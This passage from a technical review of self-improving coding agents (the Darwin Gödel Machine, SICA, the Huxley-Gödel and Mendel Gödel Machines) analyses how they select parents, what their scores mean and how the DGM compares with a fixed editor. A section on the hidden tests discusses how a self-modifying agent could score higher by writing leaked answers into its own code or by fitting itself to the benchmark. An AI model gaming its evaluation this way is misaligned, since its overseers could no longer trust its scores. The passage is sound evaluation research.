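The count prevents the common mistake of editing the wrong match, since a line such as `return None` may occur in a dozen functions. After the error, the model can retry with a longer piece of text that includes the neighbouring lines. The parent also rewrote the tool's description, which lists the available commands for the model, and added five automated tests. One test checks that the file stays the same when the old text occurs three times.

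Finally, the outer loop tested the child, first on 10 benchmark tasks to check that it could still edit code, and then in the larger stages. The child scored 40.5%, which corresponds to 81 solved tasks out of 200, so it reached the last stage. Many later agents descend from it and used the new tool to make their own edits.

A similar request led to a much weaker agent, agent 6, which scored 23.3%. It kept the old `edit` command and added modes for changing single lines or short pieces of text. Zhang and colleagues use the two agents to show that performance depends heavily on how an agent implements an idea, and agent 6's code supports this. Before saving, its tool compares the first and last three lines of the file with the original and rejects the edit if either group has changed too much. It may therefore reject a correct edit that adds a function at the end of a file.

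The two scores are still not a fair comparison of the two tools. Agent 6 built on the original editor, which could show only whole files, while agent 24 had inherited the ability to view a range of lines. This earlier improvement may account for some of the difference in scores.

### The other features the DGM discovered

Six edits led to the best agent of the software-repair run. The first added a check that makes the agent try again if its patch is empty or changes only test files. The check identifies test files by a few naming patterns, so it would treat a test file stored deeper inside a package as source code. The second edit added line viewing, and the third added string replacement.

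The fourth edit made the agent summarise older messages when a conversation exceeds what the model can read at once, keep the latest two unchanged and continue. The fifth made the agent attempt each task up to three times, run the project's existing tests on every valid patch and submit the best one. If two patches tie, a model call chooses between them. The sixth showed the agent its earlier patches and their test results before it tries again.

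In the run on programming exercises, the DGM produced much the same features. The best agent from that run can replace strings, insert text and undo an edit. It also makes up to three attempts and gets a report on the previous test results before each new attempt.

Several of these features improve accuracy by making extra model calls. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the first one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The cost calculation that El and colleagues proposed for designed agents would apply here too.

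### A fixed diagnosis with access to the hidden tests

The DGM is only partly self-modifying. The parent agent wrote the string-replacement tool, but the idea for it came from o1, and the agent cannot edit the diagnosis step.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the diagnosis prompt by hand, and it also contains design advice for o1. They note, for example, that the agent already chooses well among its tools and that endless loops can make it hang. This advice does not change during a run, and neither does the list of coding mistakes that Hu and colleagues gave their fixed meta-agent.

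In SICA, the agent chooses its own improvements, and Robeyns and colleagues found it hard to get ideas from it that were both new and workable. A poor early idea, such as caching open files, often led to more of the same kind, and each one required a long edit and an expensive round of tests. The DGM gives the choice to a stronger reasoning model, which is a reasonable way to reduce this problem but makes it harder to tell how much of the DGM's progress came from the agent. Later work makes the improvement procedure itself editable.

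The prompt shows o1 the hidden tests when it decides how the agent should change, although the agent does not see them while it works on a benchmark task. In principle, o1 could pass on the answer to a particular task. The parent would then write that answer into the child's code, and the child would score higher because it already had the answer.

Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised answers or of code fitted to particular tests. They also point out that the improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks. For example, the best agent from the software-repair run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot exercises, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

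This is good evidence against copied answers, since an answer to a Django issue would not help with an exercise in Rust. It does not rule out a milder form of fitting, in which knowledge of the hidden tests could lead o1 to choose general-looking features that happen to suit the benchmark. A run without the hidden tests in the prompt would show how much they contributed.

### When better task scores mean better editing

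The DGM's outer loop never scores self-editing directly, so the method depends on the condition that higher task scores go with better editing.

An agent that edits code by string replacement uses the same tool to repair Django and to rewrite its own repository, so an improvement in one job is likely to carry over to the other. The Gödel Agent's work on school mathematics lacks this overlap, because a better way of answering word problems does not help the agent rewrite Python.

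When the task is writing poetry, the example from *Hyperagents*, selection can fail to improve self-editing. Suppose the outer loop scores agents on their poems. One child adds a rhyming dictionary and writes better poems. Another builds a better file editor, but its poems don't improve. The loop selects the first child, which then makes the next edit with the old editor. The loop would select that child even if the child's editor had become slightly worse. After many rounds, the agents may write excellent poems but be no better at editing themselves than at the start.

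Even in coding, solving benchmark tasks and improving one's own code are only partly the same skill. A benchmark task gives the agent a problem and measures how well the agent solves it. Self-improvement also requires finding a problem worth solving, and the DGM uses o1 for that step. The jobs can also differ in length. SICA had five minutes for a benchmark problem, but one round of self-editing could take about an hour. Habits that save time on short jobs may not suit long ones.

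In the DGM's run on programming exercises, the agent used o3-mini to solve the exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit its own code. This makes it harder to assume that an agent that scores higher is also better at editing its own code. The discovered scaffold raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7% with o3-mini, but only from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude. The changes selected in this run therefore did little for the model that was making the edits, at least on these exercises. The assumption is safer for the software-repair run, where Claude did both jobs.

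STOP comes closest to measuring how well an agent edits its own code, since it rates an improver by how well it improves other programs. But Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver that gets better at improving those programs may not be better at improving itself. The share of an agent's modified copies that still work is a more direct sign of its editing skill.

### Children that can no longer edit

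A parent agent might add an option to its file editor but make a mistake in the tool's description, the structured text that lists the available commands and their inputs. The child's model may then be unable to call the editor at all, so the child could not repair a benchmark project or its own code.

Zhang and colleagues seem to have encountered this fault, because their diagnosis prompt for the programming exercises warns about it in detail, explaining where each field of a tool description belongs and which fields are not allowed. In the software-repair run, only about half of the children could still edit code. The DGM archives only those that could, so a broken child wastes an edit and a short test but does not end the run.

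SICA also keeps its earlier versions and always builds on the best one so far. Its score fell from 44% to 27% in the thirteenth iteration, but the next version reached 53%. An agent that has just edited its own files is still running the old code, so it can't test the edit by calling its own tools. The overseer's instructions require it to tell the agent to start a fresh copy or write a test script instead.

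The Gödel Agent is riskier because it edits its own program while running. Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on mathematics questions, and 4 ended unexpectedly, typically after the agent had changed its own improvement code. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 trials, and 14 ended with a worse agent than at the start. The agent usually recovered because an error-handling routine stops a failed sequence of actions and passes the error message to the next step. When the researchers removed this routine from the agent's initial code, the agent's mathematics score fell from 64.2% to 49.4%.

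A child agent can pass a test for basic editing ability and still edit badly. Agent 6, for example, passed the DGM's test with a tool that could refuse correct changes. Yin and colleagues raise the related possibility that, after many edits, an agent's code may become too complex for the agent to understand well enough to improve.

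## Choosing which version to build on

After a few edits, a search has several agents it could edit next. The outer loop chooses among them, whether a fixed meta-agent or the agent itself does the editing. The loop also determines how many tests each new agent gets and which agent to return at the end.

The rules for choosing which version to build on can change the result even when the agent making the edits stays the same. El and colleagues found this with a fixed meta-agent when they changed which earlier designs it could see. Such rules also affect self-modifying agents. The DGM scored lower when Zhang and colleagues removed its archive or made it always build on the best agent.

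### The DGM's lottery

SICA always builds on its best version so far, but the DGM picks each parent by a weighted lottery. If an agent has score a, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and n working children, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents. Agents with perfect scores are not eligible, and only children that can still edit code count towards n.

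The first factor favours high scores and rises steeply at the lower end, where a score of 0.4 gets nearly six times the weight of a score of 0.2. The second factor favours agents that the search has rarely used. It halves an agent's weight after its first working child and reduces it to a fifth of its original value after the fourth.

| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
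|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the highest score, but agent B is almost three times as likely to be the next parent. Before A had any children, its chance was 61% and B's was 33%. A single working child lowered A's weight to 0.25, slightly below B's. Agent C is unlikely to be chosen in any one draw, but its chance never falls to zero.

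Broken children do not count, so an agent that produces only broken children keeps its full weight, and the loop may keep choosing it. Noise in the tests also affects which agent is chosen. If B's true success rate is 40% but it scores 46% on 60 tasks, a typical error for a test of that size, its weight rises by half.

Weaker agents turned out to be useful. Two ancestors of the best agent from the software-repair run, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A loop that always picked the top scorer would probably have abandoned this line at the first drop. With samples this small, a drop may also be partly due to chance, and the lottery allows an agent to be chosen even after an unlucky test.

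### Testing in stages

The lottery needs a score for every agent. To limit the cost, the DGM stops testing a child after 10, 60 or 200 SWE-bench tasks, depending on how well it does. About 41 of the 80 children in the software-repair run could still edit code. If testing stopped after 10 tasks for the other 39, the first two stages took about 2,850 attempts, or roughly $17,000 at $350 for 60 tasks. Each child that reached the last stage added about $800. Testing every child on all 200 tasks would have taken 16,000 attempts and cost roughly $93,000.

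Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold for the last stage after looking at how much scores varied in trial runs. A child that does well by chance on the first 60 tasks may get 140 more, which will usually bring its score closer to its true success rate. But a good child that scores 38% by chance gets no further tests, so the lottery uses that low score for the rest of the run.

The DGM also tests each child as soon as it is created and never goes back to test older agents further. A new agent that fails its first nine tasks after the editing check still gets the rest of its 50 tasks, even if an older agent looks more promising and has had few tests.

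### Judging an agent by its descendants

As in the poetry example, an agent's own score can be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) call this the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch" in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Their self-modifying system, the HGM, rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. The details and results below come from the paper's conference version (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026).

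Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, a concept that Wang and colleagues take from Julian Huxley. They define the clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a as

$$\text{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here C(a) is the agent's clade when the search ends, and U(a′) is the success rate of an agent a′ in that clade. CMP is therefore the expected quality of the best agent in the line, averaged over the ways the rest of the search could go. Nobody can know this in advance, so the HGM estimates it from the tests so far:

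$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by all agents in the clade}}{\text{tests taken by all agents in the clade}}$$

Suppose one agent solved 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solved 24 each. The clade, made up of the agent and its children, passed 78 of 180 tests, or 43%. Another agent solved only 24 of 60, but its children solved 33 and 30. Its clade passed 87 of 180, or 48%, so the HGM rates the second agent higher even though it solved fewer tasks itself.

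The estimate is an average, while CMP depends on the best agent in the line, so several bad children can make the estimate low even when another child is very good. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more tests to agents that do well, so those agents count for more in the average.

The HGM also separates making new agents from testing old ones. At each step, the loop does the following:

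1. It compares the number of agents with N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. If there are no more agents than that, it creates a new one, and otherwise it runs a test. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.
2. To choose a parent, it draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that fits the results of the agent's clade, and picks the agent with the highest draw. This method is called Thompson sampling. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes wins and gets a chance to prove itself.
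3. To choose an agent for testing, it does the same with each agent's own results, and gives the winner one task.

The ranges narrow as the budget runs out, so the loop explores widely at first and later concentrates on the strongest lines. At the end, it compares agents by a chosen percentile of each range. With a low percentile, an agent that passed 160 of 200 tests beats one that passed 9 of 10, because the second result is more likely to be luck.

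### What the theorem proves

The theorem in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* connects CMP to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It states that a system with access to the true CMP of every agent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent matters.
- An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
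- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.
- Proofs cost nothing, and the machine fully knows the function that measures an agent's performance.

In this setting, the machine holds one parent and one child. It either accepts the child or keeps the parent, and it can't return to any other agent. Every agent it can still reach is therefore in the clade of the agent it chooses. An agent's CMP is the expected final result of choosing it, so choosing the agent with the higher CMP is optimal.

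Wang and colleagues fairly describe the proof as "a simple observation". It assumes that proofs require no resources, which removes much of what makes a Gödel machine impractical. The theorem also concerns the true CMP, whereas the HGM has only a rough estimate based on averages. The theorem is a good reason to consider descendants, but it doesn't guarantee that the HGM chooses well.

### How the HGM compares with the DGM and SICA

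To check whether descendants are a better guide, Wang and colleagues examined the finished tree from each system's run. They compared the best score among each agent's descendants with the system's rating of that agent as a parent. For the DGM and SICA, that rating was the agent's own score. For the HGM, it was the clade estimate, calculated without the agent's own tests or the branch that contained the best descendant, because including them would have made the check circular.

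On the software repairs, the correlation was 0.285 for the DGM, 0.444 for SICA and 0.778 for the HGM. These figures give more weight to agents that were tested more. Without that weighting, they were 0.406, 0.444 and 0.512. The HGM's lead was then much smaller, although on Polyglot it was large either way. The three systems also grew different trees, so they differ in more than how they rate parents. The evidence that an agent's own score is a weak guide is stronger than the evidence on how much the clade estimate improves on it.

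Wang and colleagues then compared the agents that the three systems produced. Each system started from the same agent and was allowed 800 tests. For the software repairs, GPT-5 edited the agents and the smaller GPT-5 mini did the tasks. For Polyglot, two open Qwen models filled these roles.

| System | SWE-bench subset, from 40.0% | CPU-hours | Polyglot, from 20.3% | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
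| SICA | 50.0% | Run broke down | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On the 60-task SWE-bench subset, the HGM's final agent solved 34 tasks, the DGM's solved 32 and SICA's solved 30. Differences of two tasks could easily be due to chance. SICA also had less opportunity to improve, because after 360 tests its prompts were repeatedly too long for the model to read. The order is the same on Polyglot, where the HGM again leads the DGM by only about two tasks.

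The difference in computing time is much larger. On the software repairs, the HGM used 517 CPU-hours and the DGM used 1,231, or 2.4 times as many. Both ran 800 tests, so the HGM did not save time by testing less. The HGM starts a new job whenever a processor becomes free, which Wang and colleagues expected to reduce the hours. Much of the saving may therefore come from better scheduling, which the DGM could adopt without changing how it chooses versions. CPU-hours also leave out the fees for model calls, which make up much of the cost of such a search.

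This scheduling tends to make a new agent's first results look too good, because agents usually finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests, after which their success rates fell quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

In a larger run that used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, the HGM raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The score also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks that the search had not used, from a related benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. This is better evidence that the HGM improves agents, but the run did not include the DGM or SICA for comparison, so it does not test the selection rule.

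Wang and colleagues also describe the resulting agent as "human-level", meaning that it matches the best agents designed by people. With GPT-5, it solved 57.3% of SWE-bench Lite, against 56.7% for SWE-agent, the leading human-designed system. But SWE-agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, so the difference may reflect the models as well as the scaffolds. When both used GPT-5 mini, the new agent solved 49.0% and SWE-agent 47.6%, a difference of about four tasks out of 300.

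### Giving the editor more to compare

The HGM changes how the loop chooses a parent, but the editor still learns from one failed task at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the HGM's selection rules and change what the editor reads. In their system, the MGM, each edit starts from one of three kinds of evidence:

- **One failure:** a record of the agent failing a task, as in the DGM and the HGM.
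- **One agent, two tasks:** records of the same agent on different tasks, at least one of which it failed. The editor looks for a pattern behind the results.
- **Two agents, one task:** records of agents from different lines on the same task, which at least one of them failed. The editor looks for a difference in behaviour that could help.

The loop picks at random among the kinds that are available. It also favours test tasks that some agent has already failed, so that more agents have tasks in common. When the loop compares two agents and the HGM's rule has picked one that solved the shared task while the other failed it, the loop instead edits the one that failed. That agent does not receive the other's source code, so it has to work out from the record what the other did better and build that into its own code.

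Comparison is meant to help by narrowing down the possible causes of a failure. If an agent fails a task that requires five abilities, any of the five could be missing. If it also fails a second task that shares only two of those abilities, and both failures have the same cause, only two candidates remain. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model of agents and then simulate searches. The MGM's advantage disappears in the simulation when they assume that comparisons do not make a correct fix more likely. The simulation therefore shows what would follow if comparison helps, but testing whether it does requires experiments with real agents.

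In those experiments, the HGM and the MGM both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each had 24 edits and 200 tests, an average of only eight tests per agent during the search. The first two rows of the table show results on the benchmarks used for the search. The last two rows show how the agents from the Polyglot search did on parts of two other benchmarks, one with harder repairs and one with projects in several languages.

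| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the HGM's agent solved three more tasks than the starting agent, and the MGM's agent solved three more than the HGM's. These gaps are too small to support a conclusion. The gap on Polyglot is about nine exercises, and the MGM's agent also reached 93.3% on the full set of 225. The results on the other two benchmarks are useful because the search could not have fitted the agents to those tasks.

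One result is a reason for caution even about Polyglot. When Liu and colleagues removed the MGM's comparison between agents, it could still compare one agent's results on different tasks, but it scored 74.6%, lower than the HGM's 77.9%. Either comparing results across tasks lowers the score when used alone, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to few runs.

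### Scoring an edit before running it

An HGM agent with no tests and no descendants gets a random draw that doesn't depend on its code. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, try to predict from an edit's text whether the edit is worth testing. Their agents have a much smaller scaffold than the DGM's, with a system prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs unit tests and retries once.

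The method begins with a calibration stage. The model proposes 96 edits, and the researchers measure how well each edited agent does on 16 problems, with four attempts at each. An embedding model, which represents text as a list of numbers, turns each edit into 1,536 numbers, and a random projection reduces these to eight. An ordinary linear regression then predicts the score of an edited agent:

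$$\hat{v} = b + w_0 R + \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i e_i$$

Here R is the parent's success rate, the e's are the eight numbers that represent the edit, and the regression sets b and the w's. At each step of the search, the model proposes eight edits, and the loop tests only the one with the highest predicted score. The loop keeps the best four agents as possible parents and stops after 24 steps.

Darzi and colleagues compared this with the HGM's way of choosing parents. Their version of the HGM gives every child the same full set of tests, instead of testing one task at a time as the original does. They also ran their own method with only the parent's success rate as a predictor. The benchmarks were Polyglot and HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems. Each figure is the average of 12 runs on problems the search had not used.

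| Method | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Best edit from calibration | 85.1% | 60.6% | 82.8% | 24.2% |
| HGM's choice of parent | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Prediction from parent only | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| Prediction from parent and edit | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

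The full prediction has the highest average in every column, but its lead over HGM's rule is small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the lead is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7. The predicted scores correlate only weakly with the measured scores, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

The text of an edit seems to contain some useful information. At the first step, all eight proposals have the same parent, so only the text can distinguish them. In all four settings, the edits that the full method chose at this step scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than those chosen without the text.

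The new method's search needs far fewer tests. It tries 24 children, while HGM's rule tries 144 on Polyglot and 176 on HumanEval+. But calibration uses up the tests saved, so both methods take 9,280 tests per run on Polyglot and 8,496 on HumanEval+. Calibration accounts for about 83% of the new method's tests on Polyglot and about 86% on HumanEval+. The method would save tests overall only if one calibration could serve several searches, but Darzi and colleagues repeat it for every run. These totals also leave out the work of writing eight edits for each one that the loop tests.

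### Letting the model choose

The formulas above all stay fixed during a run. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) instead has the model choose the parent. The model reads the scores and history of earlier versions, picks one, and records why it chose that version, what improvement it expects and what result would show that it was wrong. After editing, it also decides which new versions to keep. It can keep a weaker one based on a different idea, but it doesn't control the scoring.

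A model can use information that a score leaves out. It might pick a promising version that did badly only because of a small bug, whereas the DGM's random draw would give that version a low weight. The model's reasoning might also lead to a poor choice, and no rule guarantees every version a chance of being chosen. On text-based games, Zhou's system raised scores by 15 to 39 points in four environments and made no progress in the hardest, NetHack. These gains are measured from the starting scaffold, so they do not show whether the model chooses parents better than a formula would.

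## One system run with and without a fixed meta-agent

Testing whether self-modification itself helps requires two runs that differ only in which agent makes the edits. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with the DGM in 2025. Each parent edited its own code in one version, while the starting agent g0 made every edit in the other.

The rest of the set-up was the same. Both versions started with the same agent and ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new child. Both kept the working children in an archive and chose parents by the same weighted random selection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) made all the edits. Newer models have far surpassed the ones in this experiment, so the gap between the versions matters more than the scores.

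The pseudocode for the two versions differs only in the line that creates a child, so o1 presumably proposed the changes in both. If so, the comparison tests how well each editor carries out a request, but not whether an agent gets better at finding its own weaknesses.

The version with g0 only loosely resembles Meta Agent Search, the method of Hu and colleagues. Meta Agent Search shows its meta-agent the whole archive and asks for a new design, whereas g0 receives one parent and one request. This makes g0 a better control for the DGM, but its results are weak evidence of how Meta Agent Search would perform on software repairs.

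### Scores of the four versions

Zhang and colleagues also ran two versions in which agents still edited themselves but the loop chose parents differently. One always built on the highest-scoring agent, as SICA does. The other kept no archive and always built on the latest child that could still edit code.

| Editor | Agent edited next | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
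|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | – | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Parent edits itself | Lottery over the archive (full DGM) | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | Lottery over the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Parent edits itself | Best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |
| Parent edits itself | Latest working agent, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

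The fixed editor raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM, and the Polyglot score by 14 points, compared with 24. About three-fifths of the improvement therefore came without self-modification.

Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed version improved in the early iterations and then levelled off. This is expected, since the two editors start out identical. But the best score so far eventually levels off in almost any search, so the shape of the curve in one run is weak evidence.

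A fixed meta-agent with parents chosen by lottery did about as well as a self-modifying agent that always built on the best version. They differed by 0.7 points on SWE-bench and one exercise on Polyglot. In this experiment, how the loop chose parents mattered about as much as whether the agent could edit itself.

Zhang and colleagues did not run a fixed editor that always builds on the best agent, so it is unclear whether the two advantages add up. If they do, that version would score about 29% on SWE-bench. If it scored about 39% instead, self-editing would help only in combination with the lottery. The lottery's own advantage may also be smaller than it appears in the table. In a later comparison by Wang and colleagues, the DGM beat SICA by only two tasks out of 60, even though SICA's run broke down partway.

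The version without an archive gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, so self-modification alone achieved very little. But this version also doesn't select for higher scores. Its loop replaces the current agent with any child that can still edit code, even one that scores lower. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a search without an archive would perform if it accepted a child only when the score rose.

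### Forty-one working children against twenty-six

The full DGM also produced a larger share of children that still work, which is the more direct sign of editing skill. In its run, 41 of 80 children worked (51.3%), compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) in the run with a fixed meta-agent. The difference would be about 2.4 standard errors if the edits were independent, but they are not fully independent, because a parent with awkward code may produce several broken children.

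Self-editing went with a higher share of working children only where the loop also favoured high scorers. The agents in the version without an archive also edited themselves, and they too produced only 26 working children. Better tools are therefore probably not the whole explanation, even though the fixed editor rewrites a whole file for every change and the files get longer as features accumulate. The pattern fits the DGM's assumption that agents with better task scores are better editors.

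A rise in the share of working children during the run would be stronger evidence that editing had improved, but Zhang and colleagues give only one total for each version. They have released the model logs from their experiments, so other researchers could count the broken children at each stage.

Because the full DGM produced more working children, it had 41 candidates for the best agent, compared with 26 for the fixed version. Having more candidates may explain part of the 11-point gap, even if the typical candidate was no better.

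### How likely the gap is to be chance

The table of results in the DGM paper has no task counts, but the scores allow a reasonable guess. A score of 39.0% fits 78 of 200 SWE-bench tasks and no whole number out of 60. The full DGM's 50.0% would then be 100 of 200. (The 39.7% fits neither 60 nor 200. It would fit 79 of 199, so one task may have failed to run.) On these counts, the standard error of the difference between the full DGM and the fixed version is

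$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times 0.50}{200}+\frac{0.39\times 0.61}{200}}\approx 0.049$$

The 11-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Two equally good agents would differ by at least that much in about 3% of such tests. On Polyglot, the agents solved 19 and 14 of 50 exercises, a gap of about 1.1 standard errors. Equally good agents would show a gap at least that large in more than a quarter of such tests.

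The two agents attempted the same tasks, but this calculation ignores that. Only the tasks that exactly one of them solved distinguish the two. Suppose there were 60 such tasks among the 200. With its lead of 22, the DGM's agent would have solved 41 of them and the other agent 19, a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. So the two final agents probably differ in quality, at least on this sample, which consists mostly of Django issues.

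Another run of either method could end with a better or worse agent, so a difference between two agents does not establish a difference between the methods. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full DGM, and only on Polyglot, where three runs had a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores on 50 exercises are multiples of 2%, so the three runs must have scored 38%, 42% and 42%. The run in the table was apparently the weakest of them.

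The fixed editor's 28% is well below all three. If its results vary from run to run as little as the DGM's did, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That estimate rests on four runs, and a related system varied more. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues ran an extension of the DGM five times with the same Polyglot settings and got a median score of 34%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 38%. With so few runs, an interval calculated this way stretches from the lowest result to the highest, so the weakest of the five runs beat the DGM's fixed-editor run by just one exercise.

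Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the DGM "significantly outperforms" the versions without self-modification or an archive. The version with the fixed editor was run only once, which is too little to show that the DGM's lead over it is statistically significant. The lead over the version without an archive is much larger, at 27 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot, and is hard to attribute to chance.

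### The luck of the best agent

When a search creates many agents and reports the best one, that agent's score usually reflects some luck as well as skill. If 26 agents all had a true success rate of 30% and each was tested on 50 separate tasks, the best score would average about 43%. With 41 such agents, it would average about 44%.

This effect inflates the scores of both versions of the DGM, and those of the full version only slightly more, so it explains little of the gap between them. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent, which was not selected for its score, got 14.0% and 14.2%. The improvement therefore shrank from 24 points to 16.5, partly through luck and perhaps partly because some changes suited those 50 exercises.

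Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for the fixed editor's best agent on all of Polyglot, so it is unclear how much of the 10-point gap would remain on the full benchmark. The problem is smaller on SWE-bench because strong agents attempt 140 further tasks, though their final score still includes the 60 tasks used to select them.

### Equal iterations, unequal spending

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the full DGM's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks. The version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000. All three versions ran for the same number of iterations, but the comparison did not control for cost.

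Some of the extra spending resulted from the DGM's success. Its 15 additional working children each attempted at least 50 more tasks, which added about $4,400 at the paper's rates. The rest probably went to agents that reached the 200-task stage, at about $800 each, and to better agents that cost more to run because they try each task several times.

For $22,000, the fixed editor could have run for about 176 iterations at the same cost per iteration. At the same success rate, it would have produced about 57 working children, more than the full DGM's 41. The money could also have paid for two separate runs, but if SWE-bench runs vary as little as the DGM's three Polyglot runs, keeping the better result would add only about one point on average. A single longer run is more likely to close the gap, provided the fixed version can still improve after iteration 80.

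Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in cost, but argue that a more expensive method that keeps improving is better than a cheaper one that stalls and may never match it. This would be a good answer if the fixed version had stalled permanently, but we can't tell that from a run of 80 iterations. They add that model prices are falling and that companies pay expert engineers to build the leading agents by hand. Both are fair defences of automated design, but they apply equally to a fixed meta-agent.

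A fairer test would have been affordable on Polyglot. Testing one child on 60 exercises costs $5, so testing 80 children costs at most about $400, plus the cost of the edits. Several fixed-editor runs, including one with twice as many iterations, would have cost far less than a single run on SWE-bench.

### A deliberately simple editor

Zhang and colleagues kept the starting agent simple so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. This choice handicaps the fixed version, which has to use that agent as its editor for all 80 iterations. Anyone who wanted a fixed meta-agent for practical work would choose a strong one, as Lee and colleagues did with Claude Code.

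A much better editor, OpenHands, was available at the time. This open-source coding agent, designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model. If OpenHands had made the edits, the fixed version would have started with an editor about as good at coding tasks as the DGM's final agent, including precise editing tools that the DGM had to invent during its run.

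The experiment therefore supports the claim that a weak editor does better if it can improve itself. It does not show whether a self-modifying editor does better than a good fixed one, which is the choice most developers would face.

### Attempts to repeat the result

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of the DGM with and without a fixed meta-agent. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, reprint the table and state that they did not run the system again. They argue that a fixed meta-agent cannot account for the DGM's result because the fixed version is not competitive. That claim is too strong, since the fixed version achieved three-fifths of the gain and matched self-modification without the lottery. Li and colleagues also provide a small test procedure with ten short Python problems, but they report no results from it.

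Other studies made similar comparisons, but not the same one. The tests of the HGM and the MGM gave the competing systems equal numbers of evaluations, but all of those systems used agents that edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues later compared fixed and editable meta-agents over five runs each, on tasks outside coding.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) is the closest repeat on software. It adapts the DGM's starting agent, including its editor that overwrites whole files, and gives it much newer models. The search maintains two lines of agents for ten generations without running benchmark tests. Each agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, looks for difficulties in those records and changes its own code to address them. In a second version, the starting agent makes every edit, working from the same kind of records.

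Yang and colleagues tested the final agents on 120 of the 200 SWE-bench tasks that the DGM used. The table gives the average of the two lines.

| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Each agent edits itself | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Self-editing solved more tasks than the fixed editor with both model families, but only by 1.7 points with GPT (four more tasks out of 240 across the two lines) and 2.9 points with DeepSeek (seven more). Both gaps are within one standard error, and with GPT one of the two lines did slightly better under the fixed editor. Yang and colleagues call for tests of how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

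Their design does avoid one weakness of the DGM comparison. They tested the last agent of each line instead of picking the best of many, so luck in selection can't have raised the scores.

The smaller gap has at least two plausible explanations. First, the new models solve most of the tasks even with the original crude tools, so there is less to gain, and a fixed editor loses less by keeping those tools. Second, SelfSearch doesn't select agents by score during the search, and the DGM's agents also gained little from editing themselves when the loop stopped selecting the better ones.

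## Making the improvement procedure itself editable

The DGM's agents can rewrite their own editing tools, but a separate model working from a fixed prompt always decides what to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues move that decision into the agent's own code and test the result on tasks outside programming. They also freeze some of the evolved meta-agents and give them a new task, which tests whether a fixed meta-agent has to be weak.

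### One program for both jobs
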